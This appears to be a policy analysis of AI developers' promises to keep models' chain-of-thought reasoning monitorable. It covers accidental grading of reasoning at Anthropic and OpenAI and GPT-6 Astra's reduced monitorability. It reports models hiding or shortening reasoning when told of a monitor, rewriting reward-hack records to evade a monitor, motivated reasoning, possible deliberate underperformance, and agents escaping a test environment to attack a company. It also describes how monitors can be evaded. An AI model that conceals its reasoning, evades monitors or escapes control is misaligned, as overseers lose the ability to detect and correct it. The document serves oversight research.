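Anthropic has given some influence over this process to one independent body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of the company's directors. Since version 3.2, in April 2026, the trust has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report and approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. That is more than OpenAI's framework offers, under which the company "may opt" to seek independent opinions.

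### Google DeepMind's instrumental reasoning levels

Google DeepMind comes closest to making monitorability part of its safety framework. In February 2025 it added an approach to deceptive alignment, its term for the risk that an AI system deliberately undermines human control (Google DeepMind, 2025). The approach concerns instrumental reasoning, which means working out what steps would serve a goal. These could include hiding the goal from the people in charge.

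The third version of Google DeepMind's framework, from September 2025, has two levels. A model reaches the first when it reasons well enough that it could undermine human control if the company took no extra precautions. The main precaution is an automated monitor that reads the model's chain of thought during critical tasks (The Decoder, *Google Deepmind's new AI safety guidelines aim to stop systems from outsmarting*). The second level is for models that might find ways around this monitoring. For those, the company says only that it is "actively researching approaches".

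When monitoring a model's reasoning stops working, Google DeepMind has promised only to do research. It has not committed to pausing training, withholding the model or returning to a more readable one. OpenAI's framework has a similar gap, because OpenAI had not worked out what safeguards a Critical model would need. But by default, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified those safeguards. Google DeepMind could have adopted a similar default for its second level.

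Even the first misalignment level in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is tentative. Most of the framework's thresholds help define how much risk the company will accept, but the company exempts the misalignment levels, which it calls exploratory and "intended for illustration only". This is reasonable for a threshold that nobody yet knows how to measure well. It also means that a model could cross the threshold without putting the company in breach of anything.

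Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in April 2026. The update merges the sections on misalignment and on automating AI research, and adds one on governance. In a newsletter analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, Frontier Risk judges the update an improvement overall but calls the governance section thin. It also finds that the framework still depends on internal judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders.

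### Developers with no known promise

Meta and xAI have also published frameworks, but neither appears to have promised to keep its models' reasoning monitorable or to avoid putting training pressure on it. Meta is loosely connected to the norm as a member of the Frontier Model Forum, but the Forum's brief doesn't bind its members.

The leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, appear to have made no such promise either. But outsiders can see more of DeepSeek's reasoning models than of most American ones. DeepSeek described in detail the rewards it applied to R1's reasoning, and because it released the model's weights, anyone with enough hardware can run R1 and read everything it writes. An American company that has made a promise about training may still show outsiders only a summary of the reasoning, so they have little way to check the promise.

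### Promises outside the frameworks

OpenAI makes the clearest promise on training, in half a sentence at the end of its study of how well models control their reasoning. It refers to its "ongoing commitment" not to apply optimisation pressure directly to the chains of thought of its frontier reasoning models. This is firmer than in March 2025, when OpenAI's researchers advised only against "strong" pressure. The commitment doesn't cover indirect pressure, or models that OpenAI doesn't count as frontier models. OpenAI doesn't name anyone to check compliance or say what it would do after a breach.

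In 2025 OpenAI assured METR, an independent testing group, that it had put no direct training pressure on GPT-5 to hide or obfuscate misaligned reasoning. A company could truthfully say this even if it had rewarded tidy or inoffensive reasoning, as long as it hadn't meant to teach concealment. The later commitment is stricter because it rules out any direct pressure, whatever its purpose.

Anthropic has made statements about particular models instead of a standing promise. Its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was very thorough and had a section on reasoning faithfulness, but Anthropic did not disclose in it whether it had trained against the chain of thought. After critics pointed this out, Anthropic clarified its practice in the card for Claude Haiku 4.5. It reportedly left the information out again for Claude Opus 4.5, which may have been an oversight. Companies leave most training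 details out of their cards by default, so silence is only weak evidence that a company trained on the reasoning. But readers cannot tell an oversight from a change of practice, and a standing promise to disclose would at least make the omission a breach. Around the same time, neither Google DeepMind nor xAI had said whether it trained against the chain of thought.

A company that trains on its model's reasoning isn't necessarily doing something wrong, because some forms of this training may do no harm and others may be worth the loss of monitorability. A company may also affect the reasoning without using any reward, for example by choosing the sample reasoning that a model imitates before reinforcement learning begins. If staff keep revising those samples until the model stops writing about misbehaviour, the effect could be similar to that of direct pressure on the reasoning. Outsiders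 can therefore learn little from a bare statement that a company does or doesn't train on reasoning. They would need to know what the company did, or to trust someone independent who had seen the details.

OpenAI's promise on reporting is easier to check. The company said it would report controllability as well as monitorability in the system cards of future frontier models, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking. It also added results from its full set of monitorability tests to the existing cards for GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.2 Thinking, GPT-5 Thinking and o3. Its framework did not require this, and the results give readers a baseline for later models.

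In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026), Google DeepMind's safety team says its published work lets companies keep chains of thought transparent for longer than they otherwise would be. The team argues that the extra time allows better study of powerful systems and investigation of early warning signs. These are claims about research and do not oblige Google to use the methods.

### Promising to monitor

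OpenAI also expanded its own monitoring requirements after its agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The next month, it announced that it was extending chain-of-thought monitoring beyond the training runs and internal uses it had considered most dangerous. The requirement now covers all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). For Astra, it covers every use that involves tools.

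OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power used to run the models it covers. NDTV Profit reported that by October OpenAI was also sending a random 5% of the activity that passed its first automated screen for further review, to find what the screen missed.

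A company can keep a promise to monitor its models while the models become harder to monitor. OpenAI's automated investigators read a model's tool use and its "available" reasoning, so the monitoring requirement still applies to a model that leaves little reasoning to read. Google DeepMind's AI Control Roadmap (June 2026) uses three measures that help distinguish a lack of monitoring from models becoming harder to monitor. They are coverage, the share of activity the company monitors; recall, the share of misaligned behaviour the monitors catch; and how quickly the company responds.

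In a hypothetical example, monitors cover 95% of activity and catch 80% of the misbehaviour within it, which is 76% of all misbehaviour if it is spread evenly. If the next model's reasoning is so much harder to follow that the monitors catch only 30% of the misbehaviour within the activity they cover, the overall figure falls to about 29%, while coverage stays at 95%. A promise about monitorability would have to concern recall, the share of misbehaviour caught, whereas OpenAI's August requirement mainly concerns coverage and speed.

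Google DeepMind plans for this loss in a roadmap separate from its framework. The company reads visible chains of thought today, and expects models to learn to hide their reasoning, either because they know that someone is monitoring them or because they can reason without visible text. It ties stronger protections to measurable steps in those abilities. This plan is more developed than the one for the second level in its framework, but the company has not presented it as a condition for training or releasing a model.

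### OpenAI's guidelines on safety cases

OpenAI's most specific rule on monitorability hides a model's reasoning from automated graders. It appears in the reinforcement learning guidelines that OpenAI published on 29 September 2026. OpenAI also recommends adjusting graders to penalise models for exploiting flaws in their tests. Together, these mean that a grader has to detect cheating from the model's code and actions alone.

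Unlike the 2025 advice, the rule doesn't depend on anyone's view of how strong the pressure was. As The Indian Express reported it, however, the rule covers only automated graders, so human raters could still see the reasoning. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not how OpenAI and its customers later use the model. The rule describes what graders should be able to see, but OpenAI's practice had already differed. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* recounts that graders saw the reasoning in some of the company's training.

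OpenAI presented the guidelines as a step towards safety cases, an idea from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practices.

*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) describes a two-part safety case that relies on reading a model's reasoning. The company must show that the model cannot cause a catastrophe without a chain of thought, and that a monitor would catch any chain of thought that made the catastrophe possible. If the danger were that a model might copy itself off the company's servers, the company would have to show that the model couldn't plan the escape without writing out its reasoning, and that a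 monitor would catch the plan if it did.

Testing the first part means giving the model dangerous tasks while preventing it from reasoning in text. If the model can still work through the steps in its final answer, the test overstates its ability to do the tasks silently. But stopping all output may understate that ability, because some models do better when they can produce meaningless filler, which gives them more computation.

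For the second part, testers help the model evade the monitor and see whether it succeeds. They can explain how the monitoring works, suggest ways to disguise reasoning, give the model a private space for planning, search automatically for better strategies and, finally, train the model against the monitor. Schulz cites earlier experiments in which enough such training produced complete evasion. A company therefore has to argue that its model met much less pressure to evade in ordinary training than in the test, since it cannot claim that the model could never learn to evade. Schulz says that comparing the two pressures rigorously is an open problem.

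Hiding the reasoning from graders helps that argument by removing the most direct source of pressure during training. It doesn't show what the model can do without writing out its reasoning, or that a monitor would catch what the model can't do that way. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI's guidelines recommend thresholds that would block a model that recognises too often that it is being tested. The newspaper mentions no corresponding threshold for monitorability.

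OpenAI's practice had advanced somewhat by 18 November, when the company said it had introduced safety cases and was testing monitorability during training and before deployment. A model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, with oversight from the board's safety committee. OpenAI has also brought in outside assessors. According to the blogger Zvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, one claim they will examine is that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any attempt at subversion.

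### The promises side by side

The table lists the main promises. Each company can change its own promises without the agreement of competitors or a regulator, unless a law holds it to what it has published.

| Promise | Kind | Trigger | Required action | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, safety framework | None specific to monitorability | High cyber capability, before large-scale internal use | Safeguards against misalignment; readable reasoning is one option | Chief executive or delegate; the board can reverse |
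| OpenAI, "ongoing commitment" | Training | Training a frontier reasoning model | No direct optimisation pressure on the CoT | Not stated |
| OpenAI, September 2026 guidelines | Training | Reinforcement learning | Hide the reasoning from automated graders | Not stated |
| OpenAI, system cards | Reporting | New frontier model | Report monitorability and controllability | Not stated |
| OpenAI, August 2026 requirement | Use of monitors | Tool use by sufficiently capable models | Monitor, and pause if staff cannot rule out a serious alert | Safety, security and research teams |
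| Anthropic, safety framework | General reporting and access | Risk Reports | Publish, with external review in some cases | Anthropic; the trust can request a review |
| Google DeepMind, first reasoning level | Use of monitors | Model could undermine control without precautions | Automated monitoring of the CoT, as an exploratory approach | Google DeepMind |
| Google DeepMind, second reasoning level | None | Model might get around monitoring | None beyond research | Google DeepMind |
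| Meta, xAI, leading Chinese developers | None known | None | None | Nobody |

The table does not include model architecture. None of these companies appears to have promised in its framework to avoid designs that reason without text, although the Frontier Model Forum had asked developers to prefer designs that need text to reason.

### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge

How long a written promise lasts also matters, and the best evidence on this comes from a promise unrelated to chains of thought. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in force until February 2026, Anthropic summarised the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless its safety and security measures kept the risks at an acceptable level. The summary made no exception for what competitors might do.

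Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) withdrew that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause for lack of adequate safeguards if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. The policy has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. It also separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

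Anthropic (2026) said that it had learned much about the policy's benefits and shortcomings in more than two years, and wanted to keep what worked while making its decisions more transparent. Its more specific reason was that it might be unable to meet the policy's highest standards alone. One such standard was protecting a model's weights from theft by the most capable governments, which the research organisation RAND had judged currently impossible without help from national security agencies.

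GovAI worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything comparable to Anthropic's Risk Reports and Roadmap. On balance, though, it thinks that honesty about constraints is better than retaining commitments that a company won't follow. It expects that whether the change does more good than harm will depend on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies respond.

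The argument from impossibility is only partly convincing, because although Anthropic could not have secured its most dangerous models on its own, it could still have stopped training them. A better defence is that a pause by one careful company may achieve little if less careful ones carry on. A company that wanted to abandon readable reasoning could use the same defence. It could keep reasoning readable without government help, but if an opaque design turned out to be much cheaper or more capable, a company that refused to use it could fall behind.

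OpenAI's framework lets it lower its own requirements in an area if a competitor releases a model with High or Critical capability there and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also publicly acknowledge the change, ensure that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. These conditions make the exception narrower than a general right to match competitors' weaker safeguards, though OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

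Anthropic's pledge lasted about two years and five months. The company replaced it in a new numbered version of its policy, published an explanation, and revised the policy four more times by July, so anyone can compare the versions. The looser promises on chains of thought leave no such record. If OpenAI stopped referring to its "ongoing commitment", outsiders would have to notice the missing phrase, as they did when Anthropic's statement on training reportedly disappeared from a system card.

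## Accidental rewards on reasoning at Anthropic and OpenAI

On 5 December, Anthropic (2025) restored the statement missing from Claude Opus 4.5's system card, adding a paragraph to clarify that it had continued its practice of not training on the model's chain of thought. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote in its *Sabotage Risk Report* for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, that it did not train models in ways that would directly encourage them to make their reasoning look any particular way. Two months later, it disclosed that part of Opus 4.6's training had involved reward code that could read the reasoning.

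OpenAI similarly disclosed in May 2026, after stating its "ongoing commitment" on training, that a grader had read the reasoning of GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of its frontier reasoning models, during part of the model's training. Both companies had given assurances that were untrue of models they had already trained, apparently without knowing it.

### The fault at Anthropic

Anthropic trains its models in many environments, each with its own tasks and its own reward code, which scores every attempt. The company tries to keep the model's chain of thought from affecting the score, but its *Alignment Risk Update* (7 April 2026) disclosed that a technical error had let the reward code in some environments see the chain of thought.

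The error affected about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most capable model. Those episodes involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. In some cases the reward code included preference models, which are AI models that score the quality of responses. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic gives the 8% figure only for Mythos Preview. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, later used the figure for all three models.

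Anthropic says it doesn't know whether the error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons, but considers it plausible that the model became somewhat better at keeping secrets or at reasoning without showing it. It says its errors in training, monitoring, evaluation and security, taken together, pose no significant safety risk at this level of ability, but that the same standard of rigour "would be insufficient for more capable future models". Anthropic also repeats its February sentence about incentives in the April document with one change: it now says it does not "generally" train models in such ways.

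Anthropic discloses a second exception to its practice, which it doesn't call an error. Mythos Preview was first trained to imitate transcripts from earlier Claude models, and Anthropic had selected some of these transcripts using filters with access to the reasoning. The earlier models had learned from still earlier ones, going back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Mythos Preview may therefore have picked up some habits of making its reasoning presentable before any reward code had access to it.

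Anthropic says it identified its process errors while developing Mythos Preview, but it doesn't say when it found this one or explain how it fixed it. In a footnote to the passage, Anthropic says it redacted some content to protect its intellectual property.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes two earlier incidents. Citing Opus 4.6's system card, Redwood reports that a separate error exposed that model's reasoning in less than 0.01% of samples, concentrated near the end of training. Claude Opus 4's reasoning had also been visible to graders, seemingly because Anthropic had not made clear internally whether it wanted to avoid this. METR and Anthropic later cleared up the confusion.

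The Opus 4.6 system card came out before the February risk report, so Anthropic probably knew about the smaller error when it wrote that it gave models no direct incentive of this kind. The most charitable reading is that the sentence described what Anthropic intended, but an outsider would naturally have taken it as a claim about what had happened in training.

### What exposed reasoning can teach a model

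In a run of one million episodes, 8% is 80,000 episodes in which the reward code could read the reasoning. The harm from this error depends on what the code did with the text, which the number of episodes doesn't show.

Suppose the task is to fill in a spreadsheet. If the reward code receives the reasoning but checks only whether the total is right, the 80,000 exposed episodes put no pressure on the reasoning. But suppose a preference model judges the finished spreadsheet and gives a lower score when the model being trained has written in its reasoning that it will make up a figure it couldn't find. If 2% of the exposed episodes contain such a remark, the preference model penalises 1,600 episodes, and the model being trained can learn to stop writing the remark while still making up figures, as OpenAI's penalised model did in 2025. If instead a crude program searches everything the model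 wrote for the correct total, it could reward the model for mentioning that number in its reasoning, which might make the reasoning stranger but not less candid.

Readers disagreed about whether Claude's reasoning affected its rewards. Under *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*, the Alignment Forum's copy of Redwood's post, one commenter argued that the reasoning was irrelevant because computer use, office work and science problems have results that a program can verify. Someone replied that a reward model's instructions often include general standards of good behaviour, and that even a model asked only about task completion would mark down a stated plan to cheat. The reply is more convincing, since Anthropic says preference models saw some of the reasoning and that the error "would have applied some supervision" to it. But the first commenter may be right about many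 of the 80,000 episodes.

Redwood Research offers a rough way to quantify the pressure. Rewards vary between episodes, and some of that variation may come from what the grader read in the reasoning. If the standard deviation of the reasoning's effect on the reward is one hundredth that of the whole reward, training on 80,000 exposed episodes should change the reasoning about as much as training on 800 episodes in which the reasoning alone decided the reward. If the ratio is one in ten thousand, the equivalent is eight episodes. Redwood derives this rule for a very simple training algorithm that changes the model in small steps. It knows of no strong evidence against the rule, but expects that the companies' training teams know much more. Anthropic's description of the error doesn't include the ratio.

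The timing of an error can also matter. If a training run had a million episodes, the earlier error in Opus 4.6 would have affected fewer than 100 of them. Redwood Research thinks the error could still plausibly have affected the model's behaviour because those episodes came near the end of training.

Anthropic's tests of the finished model don't settle the question either. In SHADE-Arena, testers ask a model to do an ordinary task while secretly completing a second one, and a monitor tries to catch it. Among attempts with long chains of thought, earlier models almost never completed the second task undetected, while Mythos Preview did so about 3.8% of the time. Anthropic calls this a modest but notable sign that the model can better control what it writes in its reasoning. The error may have contributed, but so may the model's greater general ability. Comparing it with Opus 4.6 can't separate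 the two, because Opus 4.6 had the same error in its training. Mythos Preview was also worse than Opus 4.6 at keeping a password secret through a long conversation, which is hard to reconcile with it having become better at secrecy in general.

Anthropic also replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase and found that the model solved them just as well. This is good evidence that the model wasn't using a private code in its mathematical reasoning. But grading the reasoning is more likely to teach a model to leave things out than to use a code, and this test wouldn't detect omissions because the paraphrase would leave out the same things.

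### Redwood's criticism of Anthropic

Redwood Research thinks the error did some direct harm because it leaves less reason to trust the affected models' reasoning. Its larger complaint is that Anthropic made this kind of mistake more than once and could have caught it with little effort.

Redwood says that someone who knew what to look for could probably have found the 8% error by reading the exact input to the reward code in 100 random samples. If each sample has an 8% chance of containing exposed reasoning, the chance that none of the 100 contains any is 0.92^100, or about 1 in 4,000. The Opus 4.6 error would have been much harder to find this way, because at a rate of 0.01%, 100 samples have only about a 1% chance of including an affected one.

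An automatic check could cover far more episodes. Redwood suggests taking random episodes, changing only the reasoning, and running the reward code again. If the score changes by more than its usual random variation, the reward depends on the reasoning. A company could use the same test to measure how strongly the reasoning affects the score, which matters more than the number of exposed episodes. Some of the edits would have to add or remove admissions of cheating, because a grader that reacts only to those admissions would give the same score after most random changes.

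Redwood estimates that noticing the fault in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 should have taken one person a few hours, and that a process to catch most faulty environments before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks. Outsiders tend to underestimate work inside a company, but even if the second estimate is ten times too low, the process would have taken less than half a year of one employee's time. Redwood's explanation, which it calls wild speculation, is that many teams were building environments in parallel, any of them could make the mistake, and nobody was responsible for checking them all.

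Redwood is mainly concerned about later models. It expects companies to hand more of AI development to AI systems, which may overlook errors like these or even want to undermine safety work. Companies also plan to test whether models are safe, and a test becomes misleading when similar material has leaked into training. Later models trained on transcripts from affected models may partly inherit any concealment.

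Redwood doesn't take these incidents as typical of Anthropic's safety work. It also concedes that Anthropic's risk report relied little on being able to monitor the chain of thought, so protecting it was not a top priority. The April document largely supports this. In it, Anthropic says that reading a model's reasoning is generally not a reliable way to detect attempts at harm. It rates monitoring as only a "weak" mitigating factor for four of the six routes to serious harm it considers. One of these is a model copying itself to an outside server, even though Anthropic thinks a model attempting this would probably have to make the plan obvious in its reasoning.

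Still, Anthropic relied on the reasoning to some extent. It is moderately confident that Mythos Preview did not deceive its testers, partly because the model seems bad at keeping secrets and at complex reasoning that it doesn't write down. The error might have improved those abilities. Anthropic measured them after training, so the results should reflect any improvement, unless the tests were inaccurate or the model deliberately did badly on them. Anthropic thinks deliberate failure is unlikely but cannot rule it out.

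The promise not to train against monitors supports another part of Anthropic's case. In one exercise, Mythos Preview rewrote records of reward hacks so that the monitor used during training would miss them. With up to 50 attempts and access to the monitor's reasoning, it got about 40% of the hacks rated below the level that would count as a severe issue. Anthropic considers this setting unrealistically hard because it doesn't train against that monitor. The 8% error didn't break that condition, since the reward code with access to the reasoning was separate from that monitor. But the argument depends on Anthropic knowing what its training rewards, and the error showed gaps in that knowledge.

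Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote Redwood Research's post, doubts that the accidents caused most of the damage. He guesses that Claude models put significantly less of their thinking into the chain of thought than OpenAI's models do, and that Anthropic's training is largely responsible. Claude doesn't distinguish strongly between its reasoning and its answer, and sometimes does its thinking in the answer, so rewards for good answers also shape how it thinks. Anthropic mentions the same possibility for Mythos Preview. If Greenblatt is right, the reasoning could have become much less candid even if Anthropic had kept every grader from seeing it.

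### OpenAI's scan of past training

Redwood Research's post also praised OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" in keeping optimisation pressure off its models' reasoning. Redwood had noticed that models such as o3 openly described their intent to misbehave, and had heard that OpenAI staff worked hard to prevent such pressure. OpenAI made its disclosure after the post. Redwood knows the field well and had contacts at the company, but it could not tell from one model's openness what graders had read while OpenAI trained other models.

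OpenAI found its fault by building a system that automatically detects when training grades the chain of thought, then scanning earlier training runs with it. According to Redwood Research's review of OpenAI's analysis, the scan showed that AI graders had been able to read the reasoning in some of the reinforcement learning for recent models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI used the affected grader in 1.5% of episodes. Redwood hopes the detection system will prevent the fault from recurring.

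OpenAI then investigated whether the fault had made the models harder to monitor, and concluded that a substantial effect was unlikely. It had three main kinds of evidence:

- **The grader's scores.** Access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the rewards that the affected graders gave.
- **The models' monitorability.** OpenAI's monitorability score stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI also reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected, but it did not rerun GPT-5.4 Thinking.
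- **Deliberate grading of reasoning.** In separate experiments, OpenAI applied various amounts of this training and looked for changes in the reasoning, such as a more confident tone. The amounts tested were not enough to change the properties it measured. All but one of the experiments exposed more samples than the fault had exposed in any released model.

The rerun is the strongest of these for the model it covers, because it comes closest to showing what would have happened otherwise. Anthropic's report contains no comparable experiment for the 8% error. OpenAI may have rerun only the smaller case because retraining a large reasoning model is presumably much more expensive, but GPT-5.4 Thinking is the model whose reasoning people most want to monitor.

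### What OpenAI's evidence leaves open

Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI, writing that the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about deploying the affected models. Its remaining concern is about effects too small or too specific for OpenAI's measurements to detect.

The comparison of graders, for example, could miss a small effect. OpenAI found that a grader that saw the reasoning agreed with one that didn't about as often as two graders that didn't see it agreed when their instructions differed slightly. Suppose that small differences in wording make graders disagree in 3% of cases. If seeing the reasoning changed the score in another 1%, OpenAI might not be able to distinguish that effect from the ordinary disagreements.

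Redwood gives a hypothetical example of how a small effect might matter. If GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader lowered the score only in those cases, a run of a million episodes would include 15 penalties. Over the run, the model might learn to stop mentioning the desire, while the rest of its reasoning and its monitorability score stayed the same.

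Redwood overstates the pressure in this example tenfold. It multiplies 1.5% by 0.1% and gets 1.5 in 10,000, but the answer is 1.5 in 100,000. The correction weakens the example, but the concern remains because frontier training runs are so large. Redwood guesses that the whole run might have involved ten trillion tokens (a token is a short piece of text). If seeing the reasoning changed the score in 1% of the affected episodes, the episodes with changed scores would contain about 1.5 billion tokens. Redwood thinks this might be more training than in almost any published study of how quickly reinforcement learning damages monitorability. OpenAI knows the true scale but withheld it as commercially sensitive.

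OpenAI's own experiments are a partial answer, since most of them exposed more samples than the fault did. But they did not test how quickly a model learns to stop mentioning a rare and alarming thought, which may differ from how quickly it learns to sound confident. Redwood asked for new experiments on properties of that kind. OpenAI staff told Redwood that they considered its example unlikely but could not share their reasons. Redwood accepts that they may already know it didn't happen, because people or AI monitors had read enough of the episodes to notice.

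Redwood estimates a roughly 3% chance that the fault taught the models to suppress mentions of power-seeking goals or other concerning things. Even if it did, Redwood expects that a model's reasoning would probably still reveal an attempt to do something damaging. The larger loss would be evidence about the model's goals, and researchers might miss a warning sign. The problem might also spread to later models trained partly on the affected model's outputs.

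How convincing the analysis is depends on how much the reader trusts OpenAI. Redwood found it very reasonable if the facts OpenAI left out support its conclusion, and somewhat weaker if judged only on the evidence OpenAI showed. It called the post "absolutely not convincing" for a reader who suspects OpenAI of choosing its evidence to persuade. That much suspicion seems unfair to a company that looked for its own mistake, showed critics a draft, and added answers to their most important questions. But a less honest company could publish the same kind of analysis, and readers would struggle to tell the difference.

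Redwood also warns activists and company staff against focusing too much on this one kind of mistake. OpenAI sometimes trains models on the outputs of earlier ones, which may pass on unmonitorable reasoning. Rewards for outputs can also change the reasoning. Redwood thinks either could plausibly matter more than the small amount of accidental grading.

### Whether the rule constrained the companies

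Both companies were trying to keep graders from seeing the reasoning, at least by 2026. Anthropic says it attempted to avoid direct influence on the reasoning during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI had staff working to prevent it. Neither company seems to have exposed the reasoning to gain an advantage, so the incidents are little evidence of whether either would keep the rule if breaking it would produce a better model. They do show that neither company had an effective check in place before it trained the affected models, though an adequate one would have required very few resources if Redwood's estimate is even roughly right.

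OpenAI made a modest sacrifice afterwards by paying for the scan, the rerun and the experiments. But all the affected models named here still reached customers. Anthropic identified its errors while developing Mythos Preview and released the model to selected customers anyway. It withheld the model from general release, but its discussion of the errors doesn't connect them to that decision.

Releasing the models was defensible on the evidence, especially for OpenAI. Retraining a frontier model is very expensive, and the fault probably did little harm. But neither company had said in advance how much exposure to such a fault, or what measured loss of monitorability, would require retraining, so each had to decide after it had already paid for the training.

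Outsiders could not have discovered either fault, so disclosure depended on the companies. Anthropic disclosed its fault in a document it published under its Responsible Scaling Policy, so its general promise to report on risk had some effect where its training practice had failed. OpenAI's framework did not specifically require it to run the scan or publish the results.

The main known consequence for both companies was public criticism. Redwood thanked each of them for disclosing its errors, and urged Anthropic to fix its processes while such mistakes still harm only its reputation. That response seems proportionate, since the companies disclosed the faults themselves. A detection system makes OpenAI's September 2026 guideline on hiding reasoning from graders easier to enforce than the earlier commitment, which had no such system. OpenAI could run the scan before and during every training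 run, though outsiders would still have to trust its account of the results.

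## GPT-6 Astra and the loss of monitorability

In March 2026 OpenAI promised to report in its system cards how well its frontier models control their chains of thought, alongside how easily monitors can read them. In September it released GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model it had deployed broadly, and reported that Astra was considerably harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

### The baseline in March 2026

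The March promise came at the end of a study in which OpenAI's researchers built CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combines a question from an established test of science, general knowledge, tool use or programming with an instruction about how the model should write its reasoning. A model might have to solve a physics problem while reasoning only in lowercase letters, or without using certain words that the problem naturally calls for. The controllability score is the share of attempts in which the model follows the instruction in its reasoning.

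OpenAI tested 13 reasoning models, which scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. The models scored low even though they understood the instruction; they often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking it, then kept doing so. Telling them they were being monitored raised scores only slightly. Larger open-weight models did somewhat better than smaller ones, but scores fell when models reasoned for longer. One small mathematics model's score fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning, so more training of that kind seemed likely to help monitors.

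OpenAI cautioned that obeying a harmless instruction about lowercase letters is only a proxy for hiding a bad intention, and that a model might be better or worse at hiding intentions than at obeying such instructions. The researchers also said they didn't know why the scores were low or whether they would stay low. They proposed using the test as an early warning.

### What OpenAI reported about Astra

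Six months later, on 3 September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with previous models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a summary published the same day, lists the decrease among the seven most important things to know about the launch.

The rise in controllability is the most striking result. When the reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for Sol's predecessor, GPT-5.5 Thinking. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 15.4% from March, because they cover only question-answering tasks and one range of reasoning lengths. But they can be compared with each other, and OpenAI found the same pattern in every type of instruction it tried. The UK's AI Security Institute ran its own test before release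 and measured 93% for Astra and 48% for Sol.

Two of OpenAI's examples help show how to interpret the score. In one, OpenAI asked Astra to alternate capital and small letters throughout its reasoning about a physics problem. Astra did so perfectly, and a patient reader could still follow every step. In the other, Astra was told not to think about a trivia question, so it described sunlight on a wooden desk and then gave the right answer. The question needed only a remembered fact, so Astra may have had no reasoning to hide, although this example looks more sinister than the first. The co-founder of a security company told TechRadar that Astra "hides its reasoning in the majority of tested cases" (TechRadar's *Why is there so much worry about OpenAI Astra*). If he meant the 60.9% figure, he misread it, because in those cases OpenAI had told the model how to write its reasoning.

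OpenAI tested what monitors catch when nobody gives such instructions by setting Astra tasks on which it sometimes misbehaved or used a hint the testers had planted. A second model then tried to work out what Astra had done. Its score rose both when it caught misbehaviour and when it cleared innocent work, so it could not do well by flagging everything.

The monitor did worse on Astra than on Sol at most reasoning lengths, both when it read only the reasoning and when it read everything, which is how OpenAI monitors Astra in practice. It did better on Astra only when it read the actions alone.

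Most of the loss came from brevity. Astra writes less than Sol at the same setting, and more often writes nothing or almost nothing, so the evidence a monitor needs is missing. When OpenAI compared chains of thought of similar length, much of the gap closed, but some remained. In a health test built around patients' opinions, the planted material shifted Astra's answers while its reasoning gave a justification that looked independent. On impossible coding tasks, Sol tended to write openly that it was bypassing a constraint, whereas Astra often described the workaround as ordinary reorganisation of the code. OpenAI says this is consistent with an increase in motivated reasoning, but doesn't treat it as proof of deliberate concealment.

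### Knowing about the monitor

In another test, OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy system, because the model hardly ever did so unprompted. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught every successful attack. When OpenAI told Astra about this monitor, without asking it to hide anything, the monitor caught substantially fewer. Astra had shortened its reasoning, and some successful attacks contained none. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions still caught every successful attack.

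*Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong in September 2026, interprets this as Astra writing less about actions it knows would look bad. That may be right, but Astra didn't always behave this way. When OpenAI asked it to fail questions on purpose, the monitor caught about as many cases whether or not OpenAI mentioned that Astra's reasoning was monitored.

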